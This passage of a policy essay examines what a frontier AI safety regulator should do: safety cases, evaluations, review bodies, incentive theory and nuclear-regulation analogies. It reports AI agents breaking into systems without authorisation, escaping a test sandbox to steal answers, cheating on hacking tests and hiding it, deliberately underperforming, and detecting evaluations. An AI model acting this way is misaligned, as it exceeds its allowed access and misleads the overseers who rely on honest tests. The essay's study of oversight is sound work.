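# The remit and core functions of a regulator for frontier AI safety

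## Safety cases, evaluations and the bodies that review them

A regulator for frontier AI safety is a public body with legal powers over the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its purpose is to keep the risks from those models acceptable, above all the risk of very large-scale harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems unasked. Few governments have such a regulator, but several are planning one and must settle its remit, meaning its purpose, its work and the limits of that work. Most of the material it would review comes from the developers themselves, as test results, company policies and written arguments for safety.

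### Evaluations, safety frameworks and safety cases

Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, count only organisations that design and train a complete frontier system, which leaves out the many firms that build products on someone else's model. Lawmakers need a sharper line and tend to draw it with numbers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would add a spending test. Under its proposal for a federal law, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would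 reach developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. (The spending test would catch a company that trains huge models before it sells much.)

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, to provide evidence about its risks. A team might give the model a series of hacking tasks, or measure how much further novices get with a dangerous biology problem when the model helps them. A score means little unless someone has decided beforehand which scores would be alarming and what the company would do in response.

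Developers write those decisions down in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how it responds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 OpenAI's own evaluations suggested that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and the company paused internal work on it until stricter security was in place (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

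Safety frameworks differ in content from company to company. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates models, found deployment safeguards in the policies of twelve companies but capability thresholds in only nine. The law has also begun to shape these frameworks. In 2026, OpenAI wrote an additional one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to cover its duties under Californian and EU law.

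A safety case covers one system, while a safety framework covers a whole company and all its frontier models. For frontier AI, Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. They took the definition from older industries. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport once showed that a plant or a train was safe by showing that its design followed the rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies no reason to think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as the alternative. They put the burden of proof on the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

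A small one, condensed from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, might run like this:

- Top claim: this AI assistant, which anyone with a free account can use over the internet, has a chance below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
  - Sub-claim: a model that stays below certain capability limits ("red lines") could not cause such an event even if it tried. Evidence: a report identifying the risks, which an outside party has verified, and the results of a consultation in which experts set the red lines.
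  - Sub-claim: this model stays below the red lines, and would still do so after a year of better tools and prompts. Evidence: the results of the developer's evaluations, a report by outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add.

Both sub-claims have to hold. If the experts set the red lines too high, even flawless test results don't show that the risk is low. Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a step in the argument a "defeater". An obvious defeater for the second sub-claim is that the model may have detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. The case is also limited in scope, and the developer has to write a new one once the improvements exceed the forecast.

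A safety case requires much more than a list of tests passed, or even proof that the developer kept to its own framework. The developer must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch of a safety case would be sound as it stands. They also report that some critics in industries that already use safety cases think the method gives false assurance, because good safety cases are so hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence on whether the method works, though most practitioners think it does.

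The sketch rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to do the damage. Once a model crosses a red line, the developer must argue instead that safeguards would stop it from causing harm, or that it reliably does not use its abilities that way. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues saw no well-established methods for supporting either claim, but developers and researchers have started making such arguments anyway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes a worked example on deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's aims. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a case that listed nine pathways by which a real model could cause harm through aims of its own, with a couple of pages on each to show why the risk was low. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, is examining four claims about OpenAI's models, which the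 blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring such behaviour out, that the models have not tried it during use inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Each could serve as a sub-claim in a safety case that does not depend on the model being weak.

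### From the developer to the decision

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, reads it together with the reviewer's findings. The decision may be whether to release a model or begin training one.

The reviewer asks whether the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim, whether the evidence supports each of them, and whether the assumptions about who will use the system, and how, are reasonable. Buhl and colleagues also propose that reviewers repeat some of the evaluations themselves. In nuclear power, at petrochemical sites and on railways, an operator cannot get a licence until the regulator has approved its safety case. Under a lighter arrangement, the regulator could collect safety cases without the power to block a release, and use them to learn or to judge afterwards whether a developer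 had been negligent. In either arrangement, review continues after release, because a new method of getting round the safeguards can invalidate an argument that was sound at the time.

OpenAI now runs a version of this process internally. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that it should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. 卜 describes the steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. When the safety argument is ready, a colleague writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in it and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to answer. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any one of whom can veto the run.

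Those guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also reported that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to staff use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the judgements, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

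OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can easily make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The dissent report looks like a useful guard against sloppy reasoning, but the author, the dissenter and the people with the veto all work for the company whose model is awaiting approval.

### Regulators, institutes and verifiers

Three kinds of outside body can do the review. They differ in what they can compel, how they get access to the model and who pays them.

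| Body | Powers over developers | Access to models and documents | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Can require information, inspect, penalise or stop, as far as its statute allows | By law | The state, or a levy on the industry |
| AI safety institute | Normally none; it tests, does research and advises | By agreement with the developer | The state |
| Verifier | None of its own | By contract, or by law where a statute obliges developers to admit one | The developer, donors or investors |

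A testing body that relies on voluntary agreements can be left without access to models even when no one breaks a rule. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before release under such agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In 2026 it had no access to some of them for a time after the US government blocked access for testing bodies abroad, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A legislature can give an institute the right to test models without giving it a say over their release. OpenAI asked for roughly that in June 2026. It supported mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by the American institute, but said the institute's role should be to recommend safeguards and "not to approve or block deployments", according to a passage reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New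 Policy Blueprint*.

A verifier is a private organisation that checks a developer's safety claims, with or without government accreditation. It may see more than either public body. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI offered them access, as each assessment requires, to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with the engineers, but it sets the terms. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that it may explain how the removals affected its conclusions. This is a decent safeguard for readers, but it does not let Apollo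 force OpenAI to hand over anything or to act on the findings. A verifier paid by the developer it checks also has an incentive to keep that developer's business.

Some bodies do not fit a single row of the table. The EU's AI Office belongs to the international network of safety institutes and can also seek fines. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator with a large role for industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

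### Why the remit became a live question in 2026

A series of break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, pushed governments to act. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI told the Australian government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). In July, OpenAI models running without their usual guardrails cheated on a test of hacking ability. They got out of the company's isolated test environment and into a database at Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI tools and also held the answers to the test. Transformer stresses in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*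 that the public never had access to these models. Anthropic disclosed that, during its own security testing, versions of Claude had breached three companies' systems. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of lost control.

A check just before public release would have come too late to prevent the OpenAI break-ins. The trouble at Hugging Face began with an evaluation that was meant to measure the danger.

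Developers were still the main judges of their own safety. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to have an external auditor or evaluator assess its controls. But the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each signatory can arrange its own assessment.

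Governments began to propose more than that. Australia announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator with the power to penalise developers, drawing on technical expertise from its existing safety institute (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). Eight days later California published recommendations that include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). British ministers promised in October to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Some developers also want binding rules, including OpenAI, which called in September for mandatory national safety requirements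 in the United States.

Someone has to test the models, decide what counts as good enough, read the safety cases, inspect the developers and, if necessary, order one of them to stop. The proposals divide this work differently, and which of these jobs the regulator must do itself remains an open question. Under the Australian plan, the regulator enforces the rules and the institute provides expertise. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts summarise it, private evaluators registered with the US Department of Commerce would review each developer regularly and report any imminent grave danger within 72 hours. Only the department could then try to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The plan for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority would give AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger part in setting the standards.

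## What makes a regulator's function core

To judge whether the Australian plan and Anthropic's draft bill each divide the work sensibly, a legislature needs a way to tell which jobs a regulator must keep and which it could pass on or drop. No method for this is generally accepted. But nuclear safety has an official list of core functions, and economists have a theory of how one duty can interfere with another. Together, the list and the theory suggest three tests.

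### Functions, powers and tasks

A function is an ongoing kind of work, such as checking whether developers' evaluations are good enough to rely on. A power is something the law allows a body to do to others, such as demanding a document from them. A task is a single piece of work with an end, such as reading one developer's hacking tests of one model.

A regulator can use a power fully without performing the function that the power supports, though the two are easily confused. Suppose a statute lets a regulator demand any test result, and a developer hands over 4,000 pages on request. If nobody on the regulator's staff can tell whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out dangerous behaviour, the regulator has not checked the results. To do that, it needs people who can read them critically, time to repeat some of the tests, and a routine for doing both with every new model. It could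 do some of this without the power to demand results, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

One power can also serve several functions, so a list of powers is not enough to identify what a regulator is meant to do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early proposal by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, suggests that a regulator may need to request information, investigate on site and require audits. An official could use any of these powers to check an evaluation, to find out whether a company follows its own safety framework, or to learn enough to write better guidance.

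### Three meanings of "non-core"

People call a function non-core for different reasons. Some functions are supporting, because they serve the regulator's purpose only by helping other functions, as payroll and legal advice do. Some are delegable, because an outside party could do them just as well. For example, a contractor can build the software a regulator uses to run its tests. Others are conflicting, because doing them makes the regulator worse at the rest of its work. The usual example is promoting the industry it is supposed to police.

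Each meaning of "non-core" has a different consequence for the remit. A regulator needs its supporting functions and will probably keep most of them in-house. It can give delegable functions to other organisations, provided its own staff can still judge the results. A conflicting function should go to another body, or at least to a separate unit, even if the regulator does it well. A minister told only that research is "non-core" would therefore know little about whether to keep the research department, delegate its work or move it to a separate body or unit.

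Functions outside the core can still be essential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes safety standards for national nuclear regulators. Its 2018 guide, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, classes research as a supporting function but calls it essential, because a regulator without it could not assess the technical basis of its own rules. According to the guide, a regulator could not work satisfactorily without most of its supporting functions.

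### Three tests

A function passes the purpose test if the body would fail in its purpose were nobody there to do that work. Judging whether a developer's safety case is good enough clearly passes, because a frontier AI regulator that never did this would be relying on developers' own assurances, and there would be little point in having one. Payroll would also pass if indirect failures counted, since unpaid reviewers leave. The failure must therefore be direct, meaning that it would occur even if every other function carried on as before.

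Incident response is harder to classify. A regulator with nobody assigned to incidents could easily overlook a warning like the one OpenAI sent about the Medicare portal. But a national cybersecurity agency is better at getting an intruder out of a computer system, and doing that well would stop much of the harm. The agency would not, however, go back to the developer's safety case to find which step in the argument was false. It seems best to split the function. Another body can contain the damage, while the regulator receives the report and reopens the safety case, which are the tasks that pass the purpose test.

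The handover test asks whether another party could do the work while staying independent of the developers and holding whatever legal authority the work requires. A private contractor can maintain the regulator's computers and can't fine a developer, so those cases are easy. (Even the computers have a catch, since some of the largest cloud companies also train frontier models.)

Writing technical standards is hard to classify as core or not. The engineers who know most about making a hacking test difficult to cheat often work for developers, which would benefit from an easy standard. Anderljung and colleagues want a process that includes, at a minimum, AI ethics and safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives. This would dilute the developers' influence, but such a committee has no legal authority. Somebody who has that authority must decide whether to adopt the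 standard, and must understand it well enough to send it back. A regulator can therefore delegate the drafting but not the decision to adopt. The same difficulty arises when private verifiers do the checking.

The IAEA similarly holds that a nuclear regulator may buy in advice but should not delegate responsibility for a core function, and that the advice does not relieve it of its duties. The regulator also needs enough in-house competence to decide what to ask for and evaluate the answers. On this view, a regulator can hand over any number of tasks and remain answerable for the function, but the arrangement fails if the last employee able to spot a bad answer leaves and is not replaced.

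The conflict test covers functions that take staff time away from the regulator's other functions and functions that give staff a reason to do the others badly. The IAEA's advice on funding illustrates the second kind. Industry fees may fund a regulator, but its budget should not depend on fines, presumably because officials would then have a reason to look for breaches that bring in money. A register of frontier models causes little conflict, since it takes few people to maintain and helps inspectors decide where to go.

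Coaching developers on how to write a safety case is much harder to classify. It could produce better arguments, save everyone several rounds of review, and teach the coaches how developers think. But a reviewer who helped to build an argument is badly placed to find its flaws. The nuclear guidance tends to discourage coaching. The IAEA tells regulators to stay out of work that is the operator's responsibility, and a companion guide, *Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, advises them not to prescribe specific solutions, so an operator may choose another approach if it can show that it reaches the required level of safety. An AI regulator could follow the same rule by publishing general advice for all developers and refusing to comment on drafts, though it would lose some of the benefit of coaching.

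The tests do not carry equal weight. A function that passes the purpose test and that no other party could take over is core even if it conflicts with another core function, so the regulator has to keep both and separate them internally. Conflict is a reason to move a function out only when the regulator could do without it or another party could perform it. If conflict alone were enough, a legislature would remove inspection from the regulator because it takes staff away from review.

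### How a job that is easy to count crowds out one that is hard to see

Economists have a well-developed theory of how tasks compete for staff hours. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage when economists had long argued that pay should depend on results. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

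The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The agent divides effort between two jobs and finds extra effort increasingly burdensome. The principal cannot see the effort, only a measure of it that may contain errors, and offers a fixed payment plus a reward for each unit of measured output. Errors in the measure make the agent's income uncertain, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that risk. The agent works on each job until the reward for a little more effort only just matches the added burden. The principal foresees this and sets the reward that makes the two best off together.

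Now suppose that the principal can measure one job and not the other. No reward for the unmeasured job is possible, so the principal can encourage it only by going easy on the reward for the measured one. In simplified notation, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per extra hour on the measured job is:

reward = (v₁ − d × v₂) / (1 + k)

Here v₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured job, and v₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured job. The agent gives up d hours of unmeasured work for each hour added to the measured job. The cost of noise, k, rises with the errors in the measure and with the agent's dislike of risk, and is zero when the measure is perfect.

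For a regulator, the principal might be a minister and the agent a team of reviewers. The team processes filings, such as incident reports and updated safety frameworks, which anyone can count. It also checks evaluations, but an outsider can hardly distinguish a reviewer who spent a week looking for signs that a model had deliberately underperformed from one who skimmed the summary. The difference may show only after an accident, if ever. The team's reward could be next year's budget, a promotion or an easy hearing before a parliamentary committee instead of cash.

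Suppose the team spends 40 hours a week on filings and 60 on checking. An extra hour on filings is worth £100 to the public, and an extra hour of checking is worth £200. When the minister sets a target for filings, the team spends 20 more hours on them, partly by working longer and partly by checking less.

| Checking given up for each extra hour on filings | Hours on filings | Hours on checking | Change in public value |
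|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 | 55 | +£1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 60 | 50 | £0 |
| 45 minutes | 60 | 45 | −£1,000 |

The minister's statistics improve by the same amount in every row. With a perfect count, the formula gives a best reward per extra hour of £50 in the top row, zero in the middle row and minus £50 in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the minister would therefore do better to discourage work on filings than to set a target for it.

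A regulator with a fixed payroll and a fixed working week is even worse off, because every hour spent on filings is an hour not spent on checking. If only filings are rewarded, staff gain by spending all 100 hours on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when effort can move freely between tasks, and the work as a whole is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a flat wage with no reward for results. This holds even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for someone who joined a safety regulator.

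The theory also applies to how tasks are grouped into jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of two workers, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The employer can then give the first worker strong incentives without harming the hard-to-measure work. The two workers should also not share responsibility for a task, because both would then bear the risk that it is measured inaccurately. A regulator could likewise have a filings team with targets and a checking team without them, and ask other experts to judge the quality of the checks.

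Another result is that an employer who can't measure the main job well should restrict side activities more severely. For example, an office may ban personal calls outright because it couldn't police a limit of 2% of working hours. Sometimes the employer should ban the more valuable of two side activities, because employees would spend too much time on it. This weakens any case for an extra function that rests only on its usefulness. Checking evaluations is among the hardest public work to measure, so a body that does it has reason to be strict about what else it takes on.

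But d can also be negative. This happens when work on filings makes checking easier, perhaps because a clerk spots an odd result and takes it to a reviewer, and the minister should then reward filings more. Regulatory functions often help one another. The IAEA notes that review findings guide inspections, and that inspections turn up matters for review. Whoever designs the remit has to ask, for each pair of functions, whether an hour spent on one adds to or reduces the time needed for the other.

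Holmstrom and Milgrom were mainly explaining business contracts, and their evidence comes from business. Where individual sales were hard to measure, for example, electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using outside agents. That fits the model, but a safety regulator is very different from a business, and its staff may care more about the work than about what a minister measures.

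### Agencies with several goals

Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, applied the argument to American federal agencies. In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), he argues that agencies do systematically worse on a goal when it is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The mechanism is much the same as in the economic model. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes Biber's explanation that without information about a goal, an agency gets fewer rewards for any success in achieving it. The magazine says such trade-offs are especially hard to reconcile in land management agencies.

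Biber's two conditions, that a goal is hard to measure and that it conflicts with other goals, must both hold. A goal that meets only one may still be pursued well. Frontier AI safety probably meets both. Its main goal is to prevent certain disasters, which would be rare even under a bad regulator, so a year without one is little evidence that the regulator is doing well. Developers and ministers can easily count the days a review takes, so a regulator that speeds up by checking less thoroughly will look better for quite some time.

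Giving every agency a single goal, as Biber's theory might suggest, may not stop the neglect of safety, because the pressure may come from elected politicians. If they want more oil, an agency that both leases offshore fields and polices the drilling will face that pressure, and so may the separate safety agency that replaces it. Splitting an agency also means that people who used to talk as colleagues must negotiate on behalf of separate institutions. When two functions depend on the same facts about the same companies, this can do more harm than the conflict between the agency's goals did.

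The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, lists role clarity first among the good practices in its *Best Practice Principles* for regulators. A 2012 OECD recommendation explains that a consistent policy on the role and functions of regulators gives people more confidence that decisions are impartial and free of conflicts of interest. The OECD also tells governments to avoid creating too many institutions or letting their responsibilities clash. This advice doesn't settle where a given function should go, but it suggests that moving a function out is worthwhile only if the conflict is serious and the new boundary is easy to state.

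### The nuclear list and the first proposals for frontier AI

The IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) sets out the core functions of a nuclear regulator, and a separate standard covers emergency response. The two later guides explain how to organise and perform these functions. Anderljung and colleagues started from what makes frontier AI difficult to regulate: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and models spread quickly. They concluded that regulation needs at least a process for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply.

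| Core function of a nuclear regulator, from the IAEA | Nearest proposal in Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Regulations and guides | A standard-setting process with many participants, which government may coordinate |
| Notification and authorisation | Registration and reporting; possibly a licence to release a model, or even to develop one |
| Review and assessment | Audits against safety and risk-management frameworks, by the regulator or a third party |
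| Inspection | Investigations on site |
| Enforcement | Publicity for breaches, fines, loss of a licence |
| Emergency preparedness and response | A possible duty on developers to report serious accidents |
| Communication and consultation | Public comment on draft standards |

Most of the rows match reasonably well, but the match for review and assessment is weaker than it looks. A nuclear regulator critically appraises the operator's evidence, both before authorisation and during the life of the plant, and decides for itself whether the plant is acceptable. An audit against a framework checks whether a company did what the framework requires. If the framework is good, the two may lead to nearly the same result. But Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that standards for the most capable models were at an early stage and that no robust, comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed,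 so a company could have passed such an audit with poor tests. No building block is specifically for checking the quality of the tests, although this could fit under visibility or compliance.

Emergency response has hardly any counterpart either. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers monitor their models after release and repeat the risk assessment when they learn something important, but they do not describe what the regulator should do when an accident happens. Under the nuclear guides, the regulator verifies that the plant has emergency arrangements and has coordinated them with outside responders, and it keeps arrangements of its own. Governments divide the remaining roles in different ways, which fits the split that the purpose test suggested.

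The two lists also differ in scope. The IAEA's list is for one body, or for several that have formally divided the work. Anderljung and colleagues list what a whole system of regulation needs, and explicitly take no position on which new or existing agency should enforce the rules. So a building block can be indispensable to the system without being a core function of the regulator. This can be true of standard-setting even in the nuclear field, where the IAEA accepts that in some countries another part of the state issues the regulations and the nuclear regulator advises on what is necessary.

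A nuclear operator needs authorisation unless the rules exempt its activity or let it notify the regulator instead. By contrast, Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest AI activities, where there is evidence of a sufficient chance of large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate.

The list made for reactors is a good checklist for AI regulation. It makes the missing emergency function obvious, but it can't show how often to inspect a company whose product changes every few months. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, depends heavily on private developers, and changes quickly and unpredictably. People also disagree far more about its risks. Hatz replies that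 a comparison can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts and because researchers can learn even from a policy that would fail for AI.

### Whether a fixed core would age badly

The speed of change is also the main objection to fixing a core. The OECD notes that new technologies and uncertainty affect regulators' objectives, functions, powers and capacities, and that regulators therefore need flexible ways of operating. A regulator whose statute named testing before public release as its core function would have been focused on the wrong activity during the July break-in at Hugging Face. Statutes are slow to amend, and a body that has hired a hundred people for one kind of work will defend that work.

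Defenders of a fixed core can answer that the example confuses a function with a method. Testing models before release is a method tied to a particular time. The function is to judge whether the evidence for safety is good enough, which would have covered OpenAI's unreleased models too. Nuclear regulation already defines functions this broadly. The same core functions apply to a power station and a hospital X-ray machine, and the regulator adjusts how deeply it examines each, which the IAEA calls a graded approach. The depth depends mainly on the size of the possible harm, but also on the technology's maturity and complexity and the operator's expertise. The regulator reassesses the depth as it learns more about the risks. Frontier AI would need deep examination on nearly all of these counts.

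Flexibility then has to come from how the regulator carries out its functions. Anderljung and colleagues want standard-setting processes that allow rapid revision, and the IAEA wants regulators to plan their organisation, staffing and skills so that they can adapt. Both are hard to put into practice, especially the staffing.

The reply is strongest for the purpose test, because it is hard to imagine a version of frontier AI in which nobody needs to judge the evidence for safety. The result of the handover test varies much more from year to year, because it depends on who else could do the work. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that governments would help create independent testing and auditing organisations. If these become competent and stay independent, a regulator could pass them work that it once had to do itself, but it would have to take the work back if they came to depend on the developers.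 Conflicts over staff hours also change as a regulator grows, since a second function that would overwhelm a team of 20 might be manageable for a staff of 300.

A legislature could therefore write the functions into the statute and order a review every couple of years of who carries out each one. But every review would give the developers another chance to argue for a smaller regulator.

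## Checking the quality of evaluations and evaluators

To judge the evidence for a model's safety, a regulator has to check whether the evaluations behind it, and the people who run them, are good enough to rely on. Without this quality control, it can end up worse off than if it had no results, because a reassuring score from a bad test may lead it to approve a dangerous model.

### Four qualities of an evaluation

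*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) offers, as a starting point, a list of four qualities that an evaluation should have: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI, the EU's legal term.)

An evaluation has internal validity if its result is true of the model under the conditions of the test and doesn't come from a flaw in the method. One threat to validity is chance. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment in which scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied noticeably across ten runs of the same test, so a score from a single run may be the result of luck. Cheating can also make a result invalid. Britain's AI Security Institute ran five leading models through 475 hacking test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity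 evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Models looked up answers online, got round network restrictions and probed the software that ran the test. A model that finds the answer online can get the same score as a skilled hacker without having the skills being tested. When the institute asked the models about it afterwards, their answers disclosed the cheating less than half the time.

An evaluation has external validity if its result holds outside the test. Meta tested Llama 3 by measuring how often the model complied with harmful requests. But Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone could cheaply retrain it to drop its safeguards. As Paskov and colleagues point out, Meta's test did not account for this, so it was a poor guide to the model's real dangers.

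An evaluation is reproducible if someone else using the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result. Many published results can't be reproduced because nobody outside the company knows the conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the documents developers publish with new models often leave out details of the method and sometimes don't name the outside evaluator.

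An evaluation is portable if different organisations can easily run it on their own equipment. OpenAI made portability harder to achieve in 2026 when it temporarily asked the British institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full written reasoning of the models under test. The institute said that the restriction made its evaluations less effective and less comparable, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). An evaluator that must change its tools for each developer can't easily tell whether a difference in scores comes from the models or the tools. Free software such as the institute's own Inspect solves much of the engineering problem, but it doesn't help when a developer restricts which tools evaluators can use.

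### Models that notice the test

External validity has become harder to establish because models can often tell that they are being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent, Exame reports. The comparison is rough because the test and the real work involved different tasks. A model may also suspect a test without writing so, and one that voices a suspicion doesn't necessarily act on it.

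Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* describes OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra, which found examples of deliberate underperformance and of reasoning about the evaluation in ways that could undermine it. OpenAI added that this doesn't mean Astra routinely deceives users. Even so, a reviewer can no longer treat deliberate underperformance as a merely theoretical objection to the claim that a model is too weak to do damage. Reading the model's written reasoning is one way to catch it, but this is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the British institute's pre-release testing that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

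A reviewer who sees only a score can do little about this. Paskov and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose how many staff hours they spent on each evaluation and how they tried to draw out the model's full abilities. They also want reviewers to have access to versions of the model without safeguards and to be able to train it further, because extra training can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss. This would at least let a reviewer distinguish a serious attempt to find dangerous behaviour from a token one.

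### Whether secret tests are better tests

Developers can also spoil a test by training on its questions or on very similar ones. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't reproduce the test. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues used a simulation to look for less obvious drawbacks of secrecy.

In the simulation, six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds. Each has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. An evaluator scores them on up to 13 benchmarks, each of which weights these abilities differently. The developers never see the exact weights, but they infer them from their scores and invest accordingly. Customers in 51 groups then choose a developer. A regulator, the media and four kinds of funders also react. Dave and colleagues ran each condition ten times with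 language models playing the developers, the regulator and the funders, and 50 times with fixed rules in their place. They measured the gap between a developer's published score on a benchmark and how well the developer served the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best.

When the evaluator withheld every test instead of publishing them all, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks in the language-model runs and widened on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, it narrowed on nine. The cause was that each secret test mixed the abilities in slightly different proportions from the public test it replaced.

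For example, suppose a model scores 80 for reasoning and 50 for knowledge. It would score 59 on a public medical test that is 70% knowledge and 30% reasoning, but 65 on a secret version split equally between the two, though it is no better at medicine. When Dave and colleagues kept the proportions the same and changed only whether the test was secret, the pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs.

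Dave and colleagues rightly offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses. They chose the proportions themselves, and the gap measures customer satisfaction, which is very different from the danger of a biological weapon. They also left out the internal tests on which developers base their safety decisions, and those matter most to a regulator. The simulation still offers a fairly modest lesson. Anyone who keeps a test secret should check that the secret version still measures what the public one did, and somebody who can see both versions has to do the checking. A public body could do this without publishing either.

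### The proposal for a European taskforce

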